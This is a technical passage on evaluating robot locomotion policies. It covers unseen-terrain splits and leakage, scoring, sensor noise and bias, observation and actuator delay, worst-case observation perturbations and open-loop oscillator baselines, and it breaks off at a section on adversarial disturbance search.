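A call to change a property can return a success message without changing anything. In *Set_actor_rigid_body_properties not working after create_sim*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of the simulator Isaac Gym reported that calls to change mass and friction returned "True" but seemed to do nothing. The reply said that GPU mode could not change some properties, including mass, during a run. To check a payload in any simulator, the tester can let the robot stand still and measure the vertical forces on its feet, which should add up to the new total mass multiplied by gravity.

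## Testing on terrain the policy has not seen

A payload or a slippery floor changes the forces on a robot, but stairs and stepping stones also change where it has to put its feet. Papers often report success on "unseen terrain", which can mean anything from a reshuffled version of the training terrain to a surface unlike anything in training.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

- A new random seed. The program that builds the terrain keeps its settings but draws new random numbers. The rubble has the same range of block heights, but the blocks lie elsewhere. This shows whether the policy has memorised particular patches of ground.
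- A harder setting of a known type. Training had stairs with risers of up to 15 centimetres, for example, and the test has risers of 20.
- A new type. Training had slopes and stairs, and the test has stepping stones. The robot may need a skill it never practised, such as aiming each foot at a small target.
- A new physical property. The shape is familiar, but the ground is soft, slippery or loose. A foot that sinks 3 centimetres into mud stops later and lower than the policy expects, even if the robot has a perfect map of the surface.

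Some test terrains are only partly new. *DreamPolicy* (2025) evaluates a humanoid on four unseen terrains, one of which leads from stairs to slopes. If training covered both stairs and slopes, only the transition is new.

### How a program builds terrain

Angarola, Affonso and Becker (2025), in *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments*, describe a typical generator. It picks a terrain class $c$ with fixed probabilities $\alpha$, draws the parameters $\theta_c$ of that class evenly from a range, and calculates the height $h$ at every point:

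$$c \sim \text{Cat}(\alpha), \qquad \theta_c \sim \mathcal U(\theta_c^{\min}, \theta_c^{\max}), \qquad h(x,y) = g_c(x, y, \theta_c)$$

The terrain classes are a slippery flat floor, waves, stepping stones and grids of boxes, with parameters $\theta_c$ such as wave height and stone spacing. Changing the seed samples new terrain from the same parameter ranges. A harder setting puts $\theta_c$ outside the range used in training, and a new terrain type requires a new generating function $g_c$.

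Most generators store the terrain as a height field, a grid with one height per cell. Sun and colleagues used patches 8 metres square with 5-centimetre cells, or 25,600 heights per patch. A height field can't represent a tunnel or an overhang. With cells that size, it also turns a 20-centimetre riser into a 76-degree ramp unless the program corrects steep faces. Terrain built from boxes has vertical faces, so a policy that learned on uncorrected height fields may catch its toes on box stairs of the same size.

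A single difficulty number $d$ between 0 and 1 usually sets the parameters:

$$\theta(d) = \theta_{\text{easy}} + d\,(\theta_{\text{hard}} - \theta_{\text{easy}})$$

In Sun and colleagues' training, stair risers grew from 0 to 25 centimetres, while stepping stones shrank from 40 to 20 centimetres and the gaps between them grew from 20 to 30 centimetres. A difficulty of 0.5, halfway through each range, means 12.5-centimetre risers on the stairs and 30-centimetre stones with 25-centimetre gaps on the stepping stones. These two courses may not be equally hard, so a report should give the physical sizes as well as the difficulty value.

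### Splitting terrain into training and test sets

Suppose we have five types of terrain and want to keep stepping stones out of training. The sizes below are invented.

| Terrain | Training, and test with new seeds | Test at a harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0–20° | 22–28° |
| Stairs, riser height | 0–15 cm | 17–21 cm |
| Gaps, width | 0–30 cm | 34–42 cm |
| Rubble, block height | 0–10 cm | 11–14 cm |
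| Stepping stones | left out | the whole type is a test |

To test a new physical property, we can repeat the slopes on ground that gives way by 1 to 3 centimetres under each foot.

Leakage occurs when the test set influences training. A common cause is a curriculum, which moves a robot to harder terrain whenever it crosses its present patch. If the generator's stairs go up to 21 centimetres, the curriculum will eventually take some robots there, even if they all start on easy stairs, and the stair test in the table will no longer be harder than training. To prevent this, the generator's stairs have to stop at 15 centimetres.

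The average curriculum level can understate the difficulty a policy reached in training. In Sun and colleagues' training, a robot that solved the hardest of the ten levels moved to a random one, so the average levelled off at about 5.5 even for policies that consistently solved the hardest level. Logging the highest difficulty reached for each terrain type is safer.

Training on one terrain type can also leak information about a related type. Crossing gaps teaches a robot part of what it needs for stepping stones, so stepping stones are not entirely new to the policy in our split. Leaving both types out of training is a stricter test. We could also train five policies, each without a different terrain type, because holding out a single type tests the method on only one new type.

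Researchers can also cause leakage by using test results to choose the final policy or tune the reward, so they need a third set of terrain for those choices. Methods that generate training terrain from a policy's failures can cause leakage too. *FCTS* (2026) feeds the location of each failure, the robot's state and the surrounding ground into its terrain generator, so using failures from the test course would leak information about that course into training.

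Even without leakage, a test labelled as unseen terrain can consist mostly of terrain within the training range. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) raises the upper limits of its terrain parameters by 20% and reports that success stays high on hills and square steps. But if a generator draws uniformly from zero to the new limit, only a sixth of the test values lie outside the training range. A policy that failed on all of those values and succeeded on the rest would still succeed in 83% of trials. Drawing test values only from the added part of the range avoids this problem.

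Test terrain can also be easier than training terrain. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) trained on slopes of up to 30 degrees but tested only up to 13.5 degrees, and it describes the test terrain as a subset of the training terrain.

### Scoring a crossing

A robot can fail to cross a terrain even if it never falls, for example by stopping at the edge of a gap. In the *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* test, a humanoid performed five behaviours on 11 terrains. It completed 94.0% of the 1,650 trials and fell in 2.4%, so some trials failed without a fall. Despite the high average, running succeeded in only 30% of trials on the tallest risers.

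*Watch Your Step* (2026) instead scores the distance a humanoid covers in the commanded direction as a percentage of the commanded distance. If the command calls for 10 metres, a robot that falls after 6 metres scores 60%. A robot that falls after 9 metres scores 90%, the same as one that walks too slowly and covers 9 metres, so the paper also reports falls. On unfamiliar terrain, its own method scored 83.1%, compared with 83.6% for AME-2, an earlier method, but had the lowest fall rate, at 5.2%. These scores are not comparable with ordinary success rates, because even a robot that never falls loses points for walking more slowly than commanded.

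The distance the robot must travel also matters. *DreamPolicy* uses 10-metre courses to reduce the influence of chance. Sun and colleagues require 5 metres, measured from the robot's starting point. Most of their terrains include a 2.5-metre platform. If the robot starts at the centre of this platform, in the middle of an 8-metre patch, it leaves the platform after 1.25 metres and the patch after 4 metres. At most 2.75 of the 5 metres would then test the intended terrain.

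Foot collisions can reveal problems before a robot falls. Sun and colleagues count a stumble when the horizontal force on a foot exceeds the vertical force, which usually means the foot has hit the side of something. They also penalise a foot that lands across a height change of more than 5 centimetres. Both measures were part of the training reward, so good results on them partly reflect that training. Fall detectors need a separate check on rough ground, where Peng and van de Panne's detector may have missed their jittering dog.

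### Blind and perceptive policies

A blind policy senses the ground only through its effect on joint positions, joint speeds and the torso's orientation and rotation, so it can't detect a stair until a foot hits it. A perceptive policy also receives a camera image or a map of the ground ahead.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a blind simulated humanoid responds to its first stair. Its policy has a memory, and during training a second network learned to reconstruct the nearby terrain from that memory. When the left foot hit the riser with a horizontal force of 790 newtons, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate overshot to more than 0.5 radians 0.42 seconds later. The reconstruction showed a coherent rising shape after about half a second, and the estimated slope moved closer to the true value a second after impact,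 once the robot had a foot firmly on the first step.

The first stair tests a policy differently from the tenth, when the robot is already climbing steadily. Steady climbing makes up most of the distance on a long staircase, so a tester should count falls at first contact with the stairs separately and vary the point in the stride at which that contact happens.

Pan and colleagues also compared how far policies advanced through a training curriculum in which stairs made up two thirds of the terrain. The highest average level was 4.2 for a simple blind policy without memory, 5.5 for their blind policy and 5.9 for a policy with a height map. Memory and the reconstruction training apparently made up most of the difference, though these levels were measured in training rather than on unseen terrain. The terrain also contained no stepping stones or gaps, and a blind robot can detect a gap only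 by stepping into it, whereas it can detect a stair by bumping into it.

A perceptive policy can fail because its map is wrong or because it chooses a bad step despite a correct map. To tell which happened, a tester can replay each failed episode with the simulator's exact height map in place of the robot's estimate. If the robot then crosses safely, an error in the map probably caused the failure. Some mapping networks also estimate their own uncertainty, as in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), the paper that introduced AME-2. A tester can check whether that uncertainty rises where the map is wrong.

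Unfamiliar ground can disturb a perceptive policy even if the robot never steps on it. In the corridor test of *Watch Your Step*, the unfamiliar terrain lies outside the commanded path. The paper's method scored 99.5% when that terrain was continuous and 74.2% when it was sparse. A blind robot that stayed on the path would score the same in both cases.

Hardware tests can leave out perception errors. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) reports that a humanoid and a four-legged robot crossed a difficult simulated obstacle course with 100% success, and that its controllers also handled terrains they had not been trained on. According to Sun and colleagues, the real humanoid relied on external motion tracking and a ready-made model of the terrain. Such a test is good evidence about foot placement, but it does not show whether the robot's own camera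 could have found the footholds.

### Training on hurdles and testing elsewhere

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, examined whether training on varied terrain makes a gait more robust in general. They trained one set of policies for a two-legged planar walker and a four-legged robot on flat ground, and another set for the same bodies on courses with hurdles. The program built a new course for every episode. The policies received terrain heights as input. For the walker, these were the heights at 50 points from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead.

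Further tests changed the friction, added rubble, altered motor strength and tilted the ground. The height input didn't show the rubble or the tilt, so even policies that received it were effectively blind to both. Rubble and tilt were new terrain for the policies trained on hurdles, and the changed friction was a new physical condition.

The policies trained on the hurdle courses generally did better, with what the paper calls "a notable advantage in some cases". The paper shows the results only as a chart of average returns, rescaled separately for each test, and gives no numbers in the text. We therefore can't tell how many falls the hurdle training prevented or how much performance each policy lost compared with its normal ground. The chart also uses "representative" policies, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

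One plausible explanation is that jumping and landing put the robot in many different postures, much like the diverse start states in Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, but Heess and colleagues did not test this. They also tested a humanoid on courses with seesaws, random forces and differently distributed obstacles, but judged its robustness from video and gave no success rate.

### Sun and colleagues' test at the highest difficulty

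Sun and colleagues' protocol is much easier to repeat. Each test job contains one terrain type at one difficulty, so a robot can't wander from the stairs onto the stepping stones. For the main results they set the difficulty to 0.99 and ran 100 trials per terrain, with a limit of 30 seconds. They switched off sensor noise and pushes, and commanded the robot to walk straight ahead.

Across eight terrains, the new method succeeded in 97.5% of trials on average, compared with 75.0% and 75.6% for the two older ways of reconstructing the ground. More than half of the difference comes from stepping stones, where the older methods almost never succeeded. On the other seven terrains, the older methods averaged about 85% and the new one 98%. The new method's lowest result on any terrain was 92%, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 96%.

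The test uses new instances of terrain types from training, at the edge of the training range. Training included stairs, gaps and stepping stones as hard as the hardest in the test. The raised platforms in the test were slightly easier than the hardest in training, at 35 centimetres compared with 40. The 97.5% is therefore an interpolation result, and we cannot infer from it how the robot would cope with stones smaller than 20 centimetres or a new type of ground.

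In a separate test, Sun and colleagues took reconstructors trained on 8-metre scenes and tested them on descending stairs in 10-metre scenes. The new method's average map error more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.3 centimetres, while the errors of the older methods rose from 8.4 to 26.4 centimetres and from 11.7 to 27.1. It is surprising that scene length mattered so much, because the map covers only 0.8 by 1.6 metres around the robot.

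We should attribute only part of the gap in map accuracy to the reconstructor's design. In the main test, each method drove its own robot, and a robot that stumbles gets worse views of the ground. When all three methods learned from the same recorded data and were tested on 850 new patches of terrain, the new method's error was about 31% lower than the others', compared with 70% to 75% lower in the main test.

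Training resources matter too. In a side experiment with three training seeds, half-resolution camera images and less compute, the full training method succeeded on 79% of trials at the hardest level of stepping stones. It succeeded on 96% in the main test, although the set-ups differ in several ways.

### Tests with a terrain type left out

*GeCCo* (2025) left stepping stones and a narrow beam out of training. Its policy moves a robot's feet to contact points that a separate planner chooses. In three sets of 500 simulated trials, where success meant walking 5 metres, the policy did about as well on the new terrain as on stairs. One conventional policy that follows speed commands failed entirely on the new terrain. Another succeeded in about 18% of trials on the easiest stones and failed on the harder ones.

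The easiest stones were 80 centimetres wide with 5-centimetre gaps, which is close to a continuous floor. A policy can evidently fail on a new terrain type even at a mild setting, so good results on harder versions of known types can't replace this test. But the comparison doesn't isolate the walking policy, because the planner decides where to step and the policy still has the familiar task of reaching a given point.

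*CARO* (2026) trained a four-legged robot only on flat ground, then tested it with five payload settings on each of five terrains: flat ground, a slope, a rough slope, stepping stones and waves. A trial was a success if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. The average success rate over all 25 combinations was 88.6%. If each combination counts equally, the robot must have succeeded in nearly 86% of trials on the four new terrains, even if it never failed on flat ground.

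Real places can be much harder. *FCTS* built courses from scans of construction sites, and the strongest existing methods succeeded in 28.4% of trials on a medium course and 14.9% on a hard one. Training on terrain generated from earlier failures raised the rates to 85.8% and 44.7%. The paper also reports that training directly on a site's scanned geometry does not reliably produce a policy that can cross it.

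### Switching off noise and pushes

If noise and pushes are turned off, a fall on Sun and colleagues' stepping stones must come from the terrain, the robot's perception of it or the robot's control. Otherwise, a tester would also have to work out whether a badly timed push caused the fall. Turning off noise and pushes also makes results vary less between trials, so testers can detect smaller differences between policies.

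The drawback is that the test is milder than training in other respects. During training, Sun and colleagues delayed the camera images by up to three frames, added sensor noise and pushed the robot by suddenly changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second along each horizontal axis. A robot often needs a longer step to recover from such a push, and on the hardest stepping stones there may be a hole where its foot has to land. A policy could therefore pass a push test on flat ground and a stepping-stone test without disturbances, yet still fall when pushed on the stones.

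Testing this requires timing the push for when the robot is on the stones. If the training pushes were turned back on, they would come every 10 to 15 seconds, and a robot that keeps to a commanded speed above 0.5 metres per second would cover the 5 metres before the first one.

It makes sense to test every terrain under four conditions: clean, with noise, with one timed push, and with both. With eight terrains and 100 trials per condition, that is 3,200 episodes, or at most 27 hours of simulated time. The clean runs show the effect of the terrain alone, and the combined runs are closer to what the robot will meet outside. It is also worth varying the robot's heading, because a robot walking straight ahead may always meet the stairs squarely, while an adversary can steer it to their edge.

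The simulator is another condition that a clean test holds fixed. Moving the *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* evaluation to MuJoCo lowered completion on its terrains by 4.9 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also took their robot outdoors, where it walked 1.5 kilometres over stairs, slopes and grass in one run without a fall. The run shows that the policy can cope with real sensors and surfaces, but one run can't establish a failure rate. The route must also have been much easier than the simulated test, because at that test's failure rate of 2.5% per 5 metres, the robot would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finishing.

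## Testing with sensor noise, delayed observations and slow actuators

A robot with an inaccurate terrain map puts its feet in the wrong places. Wrong joint or orientation readings can make it fall even on flat ground, and so can correct readings that arrive late. Noise and delay need separate tests because a policy can handle one and fail with the other.

### Kinds of sensor error

In the table, $s_t$ is the true value at control step $t$ and $\hat s_t$ is the reading that reaches the policy.

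| Error | Reading | What the tester draws |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | $\hat s_t = s_t + n_t$ | a new $n_t$ at every step |
| Bias | $\hat s_t = s_t + b$ | one $b$ per episode |
| Drift | $\hat s_t = s_t + b_t$, where $b_t = b_{t-1} + \eta_t$ | a small change $\eta_t$ at every step |
| Dropped reading | zero or another default value | when the fault starts and how long it lasts |
| Stuck reading | the last value before the fault | when the fault starts and how long it lasts |
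| Worst-case noise | the most harmful $\hat s_t$ within a fixed limit | nothing, because a program searches for it |

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of algorithms and tests for robust reinforcement learning, draws noise and bias in this way. It can also scale the noise to the usual spread of each reading, which avoids the common mistake of adding the same noise to every reading. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all of Hopper's readings typically shifts the torso height by 10 centimetres and the tilt by nearly 6 degrees, but the joint speeds by a barely noticeable 0.1 radians per second.

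Drift may be too small to matter in a short episode. Suppose the error in an orientation estimate changes by a random 0.02 degrees at each step, with 50 steps per second. The typical error is 0.6 degrees after 20 seconds and 3.5 degrees after ten minutes. A tester can start a short episode with the drift already built up, which is almost the same as testing with a bias.

Many policies rescale their observations using averages from training. The test has to add noise before this rescaling and keep the averages fixed, because updating them would let the policy keep adapting during the test. Errors can also occur in the policy's commands, and Glossop and colleagues directly compared errors in observations with errors in commands.

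### Why a bias can do more harm than noise

Suppose a controller measures the robot's lean $x_t$ with an error $n_t$ and removes a fraction $g$ of the measured lean at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g\,(x_t + n_t)$$

If the error is a constant bias $b$, the lean settles at $-b$. With a bias of 3 degrees, the robot ends up leaning by 3 degrees while its sensor reads upright. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, it stays almost 5 centimetres from its balanced position for the whole episode.

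If the error is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, readings that are too high and too low largely cancel out. The lean then varies with a standard deviation of only

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{g}{2-g}}$$

With $g = 0.1$, noise of 3 degrees makes the robot sway by about 0.7 degrees.

Noise can be worse than bias when a controller calculates speed from the difference between successive readings. The subtraction cancels a constant bias, but dividing by the short time between readings amplifies noise. With readings 0.002 seconds apart, independent angle noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 radians produces speed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 radians per second, which the damping term of a PD controller passes on to the motor.

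A bias test also needs more episodes than a noise test, because a thousand-step episode contains a thousand draws of the noise but only one of the bias. Both positive and negative biases are worth testing, since a robot may tolerate leaning forward better than leaning back.

### Worst-case noise

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model worst-case noise with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary $\nu$ takes the true state $s$ and gives the policy a false one, $\nu(s)$. The policy chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the physics continues from $s$. A push or a heavier torso instead changes the robot's motion directly.

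The false state has to stay within a set $B(s)$ around the true one. In the tests on MuJoCo bodies, this set is

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every reading } i\}$$

The readings are normalized, so $\varepsilon = 0.075$ allows each one to shift by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation. If the torso height has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, for example, its reading can shift by up to 3 millimetres.

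For a frozen policy, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The false state $\hat s$ appears only where the policy chooses its action. The equation has a unique solution, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a body like Hopper, so Zhang and colleagues use approximate searches.

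The simpler search looks for the false state that changes the action most. For a policy with mean action $\mu(s)$ and exploration covariance $\Sigma$, it maximizes

$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big) \quad\text{over } \hat s \in B(s)$$

The program repeatedly moves $\hat s$ in the direction that increases this difference, adds a little randomness and resets any reading that has passed its limit to that limit. The randomness is necessary because the slope is zero at the true state.

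A large change in the action isn't always harmful. The other search, called robust Sarsa, first runs the frozen policy and trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the future reward after each action. It then looks for the $\hat s$ that makes the policy choose an action with a low $Q$ in the true state. A training penalty keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because sharp changes would misdirect the search.

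These are the average returns of ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes:

| Body | Limit $\varepsilon$ | No noise | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Random noise made little difference, but the robust Sarsa attack cut the return by 75% to 80% within the same limits. On Walker2d, a tester who searched only for the largest action change would have concluded that the policy was safe.

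Part of the gap between random and adversarial errors comes from the number of readings. If a command depends equally on $n$ readings, random errors partly cancel, but an adversary can choose errors that all push the command in the same direction. The adversary's largest possible effect is then $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical effect of random errors distributed uniformly within the same limit. This ratio is about 6 for Hopper's 11 readings and 34 for Humanoid's 376 readings in these tests.

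These returns show that a policy can be fragile even though it passes a test with random noise. They don't predict performance in normal operation, because real sensor errors aren't chosen to make the robot fall. The worst possible return may be lower than any search has found, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an adversary to do the search. A learned adversary has made a four-legged robot fall with orientation errors within 3 degrees.

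The search also needs access to the policy network. The version in Chen and colleagues' library works only on policies without memory.

### Observation delay, computation time and actuator lag

Observation delay is the time a measurement takes to reach the policy. Computation time is how long the policy takes to turn the measurement into a command, and actuator lag is how slowly the motor follows that command.

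*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports measured delays for a robot arm with cameras. Images took about 30 milliseconds to reach the computer, processing took 5 and the policy network took another 5, for a total of about 40. When the researchers raised the network's time to 60 milliseconds, for a total of about 95, the arm moved jerkily and its performance dropped substantially. A walking robot may tolerate less delay than the arm because it has to balance.

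A delay counted in control steps is hard to interpret without the control rate, because one step lasts 8 milliseconds on Hopper and 50 on Ant. To test a 20-millisecond action delay on Ant, the tester can keep applying the previous action for the first two of the five physics steps in each control step. For observation delays, Chen and colleagues store timestamped readings and interpolate between them.

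If a policy has no memory and reads only the current state, delaying its observations by $k$ steps is the same test as delaying its actions by $k$ steps. Either way, the motors receive the action for the state $k$ steps ago. The two delays add up, so the tester can replace them with a single delay equal to their sum.

Actuator lag differs from a pure delay because the motor begins to respond at once but takes time to catch up. With a time constant of 30 milliseconds, a motor reaches 94% of the commanded amplitude when the command oscillates twice a second, but only 33% at 15 oscillations a second. A pure delay of 30 milliseconds leaves both amplitudes unchanged. At two oscillations a second, the lag and the delay shift the movement by nearly the same amount, about 6% of a cycle. A slow gait may therefore look the same in both tests, but if a policy relies on rapid corrections, lag removes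 most of their effect.

### Past actions become part of the state

With an action delay of $k$ steps, the next state depends on an action the policy chose earlier:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t,\, a_{t-k})$$

The actions $a_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are still waiting to take effect, and the policy can't take them back. To predict what will happen, it needs the extended state

$$z_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

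With an observation delay of $k$ steps, the policy receives $s_{t-k}$ and needs the last $k$ actions to infer the robot's current state. On Hopper, a delay of 40 milliseconds is five steps. The extended state, which combines the delayed observation with those five actions, has 11 + 5 × 3 = 26 numbers, but an ordinary policy receives only the 11 in the observation.

A policy that doesn't account for delay will tend to correct the same error several times. Suppose a robot is 8 centimetres off course, and its controller removes half of the observed error at each step. Without delay, the error shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. With a delay of three steps, the error stays at 8 centimetres for three steps, and then the accumulated corrections take effect one after another and push the robot 10 centimetres off course on the other side. The next swing reaches 12 centimetres, and the error keeps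 growing. If the controller removed only 30% at each step, the robot would settle, but more slowly than it does without delay.

Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, trained a four-legged robot with wheels under random action delays. Its rough-terrain policy receives its previous action and one earlier observation, which contains the action before that. For delays of up to two steps, these inputs include every action the robot has yet to carry out. Only the critic, which is used in training, receives the length of the delay. The robot later completed a 2.8-kilometre outdoor route, but we can't tell from that run how much the extra inputs helped.

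### How much an error grows during a delay

A robot standing on one foot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum. If $x$ is the horizontal distance from the foot to the centre of mass and $l$ is the height of the centre of mass, then

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{l}\,x$$

where $g$ is gravity. The growing part of the solution increases as

$$e^{t/T}, \qquad T = \sqrt{l/g}$$

At a height of 0.9 metres, $T$ is about 0.30 seconds. An uncorrected error grows by a factor of $e^{0.04/0.30} \approx 1.14$ in 40 milliseconds and about 1.39 in 100 milliseconds.

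The distance from the foot to the capture point grows by exactly these factors. After a push of 1 metre per second, it grows from 30 centimetres to 34 centimetres in 40 milliseconds and to 42 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so the robot needs a longer step.

The same delay affects a small robot more. At a height of 0.3 metres, $T$ is only 0.17 seconds, and the factors are about 1.26 and 1.77. The calculation assumes that the foot stays in place and the joints do nothing. In practice, PD control with prompt joint readings resists some of the movement during the delay.

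### Delay tests from 2020 to 2026

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which adds delays, noise and sensor faults to bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. Chen and colleagues compare six earlier libraries and benchmarks with their own, and of those six, only the Real-World RL suite has latency tests.

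The 2020 experiments trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds each, and delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps. Twenty steps is 0.5 seconds for the two-legged walker and the humanoid, and 0.4 seconds for the four-legged robot, at the Control Suite's usual rates. Returns fell as the delay increased, and delayed observations reduced them about as much as delayed actions did.

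Dulac-Arnold and colleagues repeated each action for several steps to imitate a computer that is too slow for the control rate. Although the four-legged robot has more joints than the walker, it coped better, which they attribute to its natural stability. Sensor readings that froze or dropped out also reduced the return significantly. But when they added inputs containing only random numbers, the algorithms learned to ignore them on every body except the humanoid.

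In most of these experiments, the algorithms trained with the delay or fault, and the scores come from the last 100 training episodes. The results therefore show how well an algorithm can learn despite the problem. They are not stress test results, which would show how a finished policy performs under a problem that was absent from its training.

*LoComposition* (2026) tested frozen policies with a 20-millisecond action delay that was absent from training. One policy moved a four-legged robot with a bouncy gait that left all its feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time, while the other always kept at least one foot on the ground.

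| Gait | Speed error, no delay | Speed error, 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncy | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| At least one foot down | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The bouncy policy was slightly more accurate without the delay and had reached harder terrain in simulation, but it performed worse on the real robot. In one simulated run with the delay, it tipped over after about five seconds. By the pendulum formula, an error grows by only about 12% in 20 milliseconds at a height of 0.3 metres, which is too little to explain why the speed error nearly tripled. Mistimed landings are a more likely cause. The two policies also differ in other ways, such as how hard their feet hit the ground, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the airborne phases.

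Chen and colleagues found that latency reduced policies' scores on Hopper by about two thirds. They also delayed the actions of simulated Unitree G1 humanoids by 20 to 80 milliseconds, or one to four steps at 50 actions per second. The two policies with the highest returns under other disturbances stayed up for the required 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. If the test used delays of 20, 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds equally often, a policy that always survived the shortest delay and never the others would get the same result. Reporting a success rate for each delay would show whether policies fail abruptly above a certain delay.

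Some delay tests don't measure balance. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tested two policies by feeding them observations from training and recording their commands, without using those commands to move a robot. The test added up to 320 milliseconds to the normal delay of 76 milliseconds. The policy with memory kept commanding the same leg rhythm of 5.3 cycles per second, while the commands of the policy without memory became much smaller. The policy with memory can evidently produce a steady rhythm from outdated observations, but this doesn't show that it would keep a robot upright.

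### Oscillators that ignore their sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, examined how far a rhythm alone can take a robot. They gave each joint a target angle that depends only on time:

$$q_i^*(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

The numbers $a_i$, $\varphi_i$ and $b_i$ set the size, timing and centre of the movement. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. A search algorithm tried different values and kept those with high returns. A PD controller turned the target angles into torques.

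They compared these oscillators with policies from several learning algorithms, including PPO, SAC and ARS, a simple method that trains linear policies. The table shows average returns over ten training runs, with the same number of training steps for each method.

| Body | SAC | PPO | ARS | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 444 | 1,508 |
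| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 267 | 356 |

The paper reports the same PPO return and error margin for Hopper and Walker2d, so one entry is probably a copying mistake. Standing still earns about 1,000 on Hopper and Ant, which makes the oscillators' returns on those tasks less impressive. With three times as much training, the oscillators reached 2,056 and 2,130.

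Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the first number in each observation, which on Hopper is the height of the torso. They added noise of increasing size, replaced the reading with zero, or set it to five. SAC's performance dropped quickly. PPO and ARS were the most robust of the learned policies, but they also got worse. The oscillators' score did not change, because their formula uses no observations. The PD controllers underneath do use joint angles and speeds, but the test did not disturb those readings.

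SAC policies trained with noise on the same sensor reading tolerated that noise much better, apparently because they had learned to ignore the reading. The ordinary SAC policies depended on the reading even though they did not need it.

Another test applied a force of 5 newtons in random directions, with a 5% chance at each step. This time the oscillators' performance fell too, because they could not detect that the robot had moved off course. The charts combine all five bodies, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. If each force lasted one control step, it would change the 0.91-kilogram Ant's speed by 27 centimetres per second, but the much heavier Hopper's by less than 1.

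The comparison also included a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC was faster, at 0.81 metres per second compared with 0.55 for the oscillators. On the real robot, SAC reached 0.04 metres per second and the oscillators 0.36. The simulation had left out the motors' dynamics. Motor lag would weaken SAC's rapidly changing commands much more than the oscillators' smooth ones, although the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

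### Telling feedback control from a fixed rhythm

A policy that passes a noise test may be filtering out the noise, or it may not be using the sensor. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary that alters observations reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

A policy can also rely on predictions instead of sensor readings. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a policy to predict the next compressed observation from the previous one and the last action, so it can continue for a while when readings are missing. However, its predictions can't account for a push that happens after they are made.

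A tester can check whether a policy uses feedback by replacing its observations with a recording from another episode and, in separate trials, pushing the robot. The success rates below are invented.

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact readings | 99% | 99% |
| Noisy readings | 99% | 91% |
| Recorded readings | 97% | 4% |
| Exact readings and a push | 12% | 90% |
| Noisy readings and a push | 12% | 71% |

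The recording shows that policy A walks almost as well without live readings, and A can't recover from the push. A tester who only added noise would still choose A, because policy B uses its sensors and is therefore more sensitive to noise. With noise, B does 8 percentage points worse in normal walking and 19 points worse after a push, when the robot has to choose its next steps precisely.

Delay tests should include a push, because a robot that walks steadily may need so few corrections that a 40-millisecond delay makes no visible difference until something knocks it off balance.

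## Training an adversary to find the disturbances that random tests miss

A robot has more trouble recovering from a push if its orientation reading is wrong at the time, and even more if another push follows just as it is regaining its balance. Randomly chosen pushes and sensor errors rarely produce such a sequence. A tester can look for one by training an adversary against the frozen walking policy.

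### Why random tests miss damaging sequences

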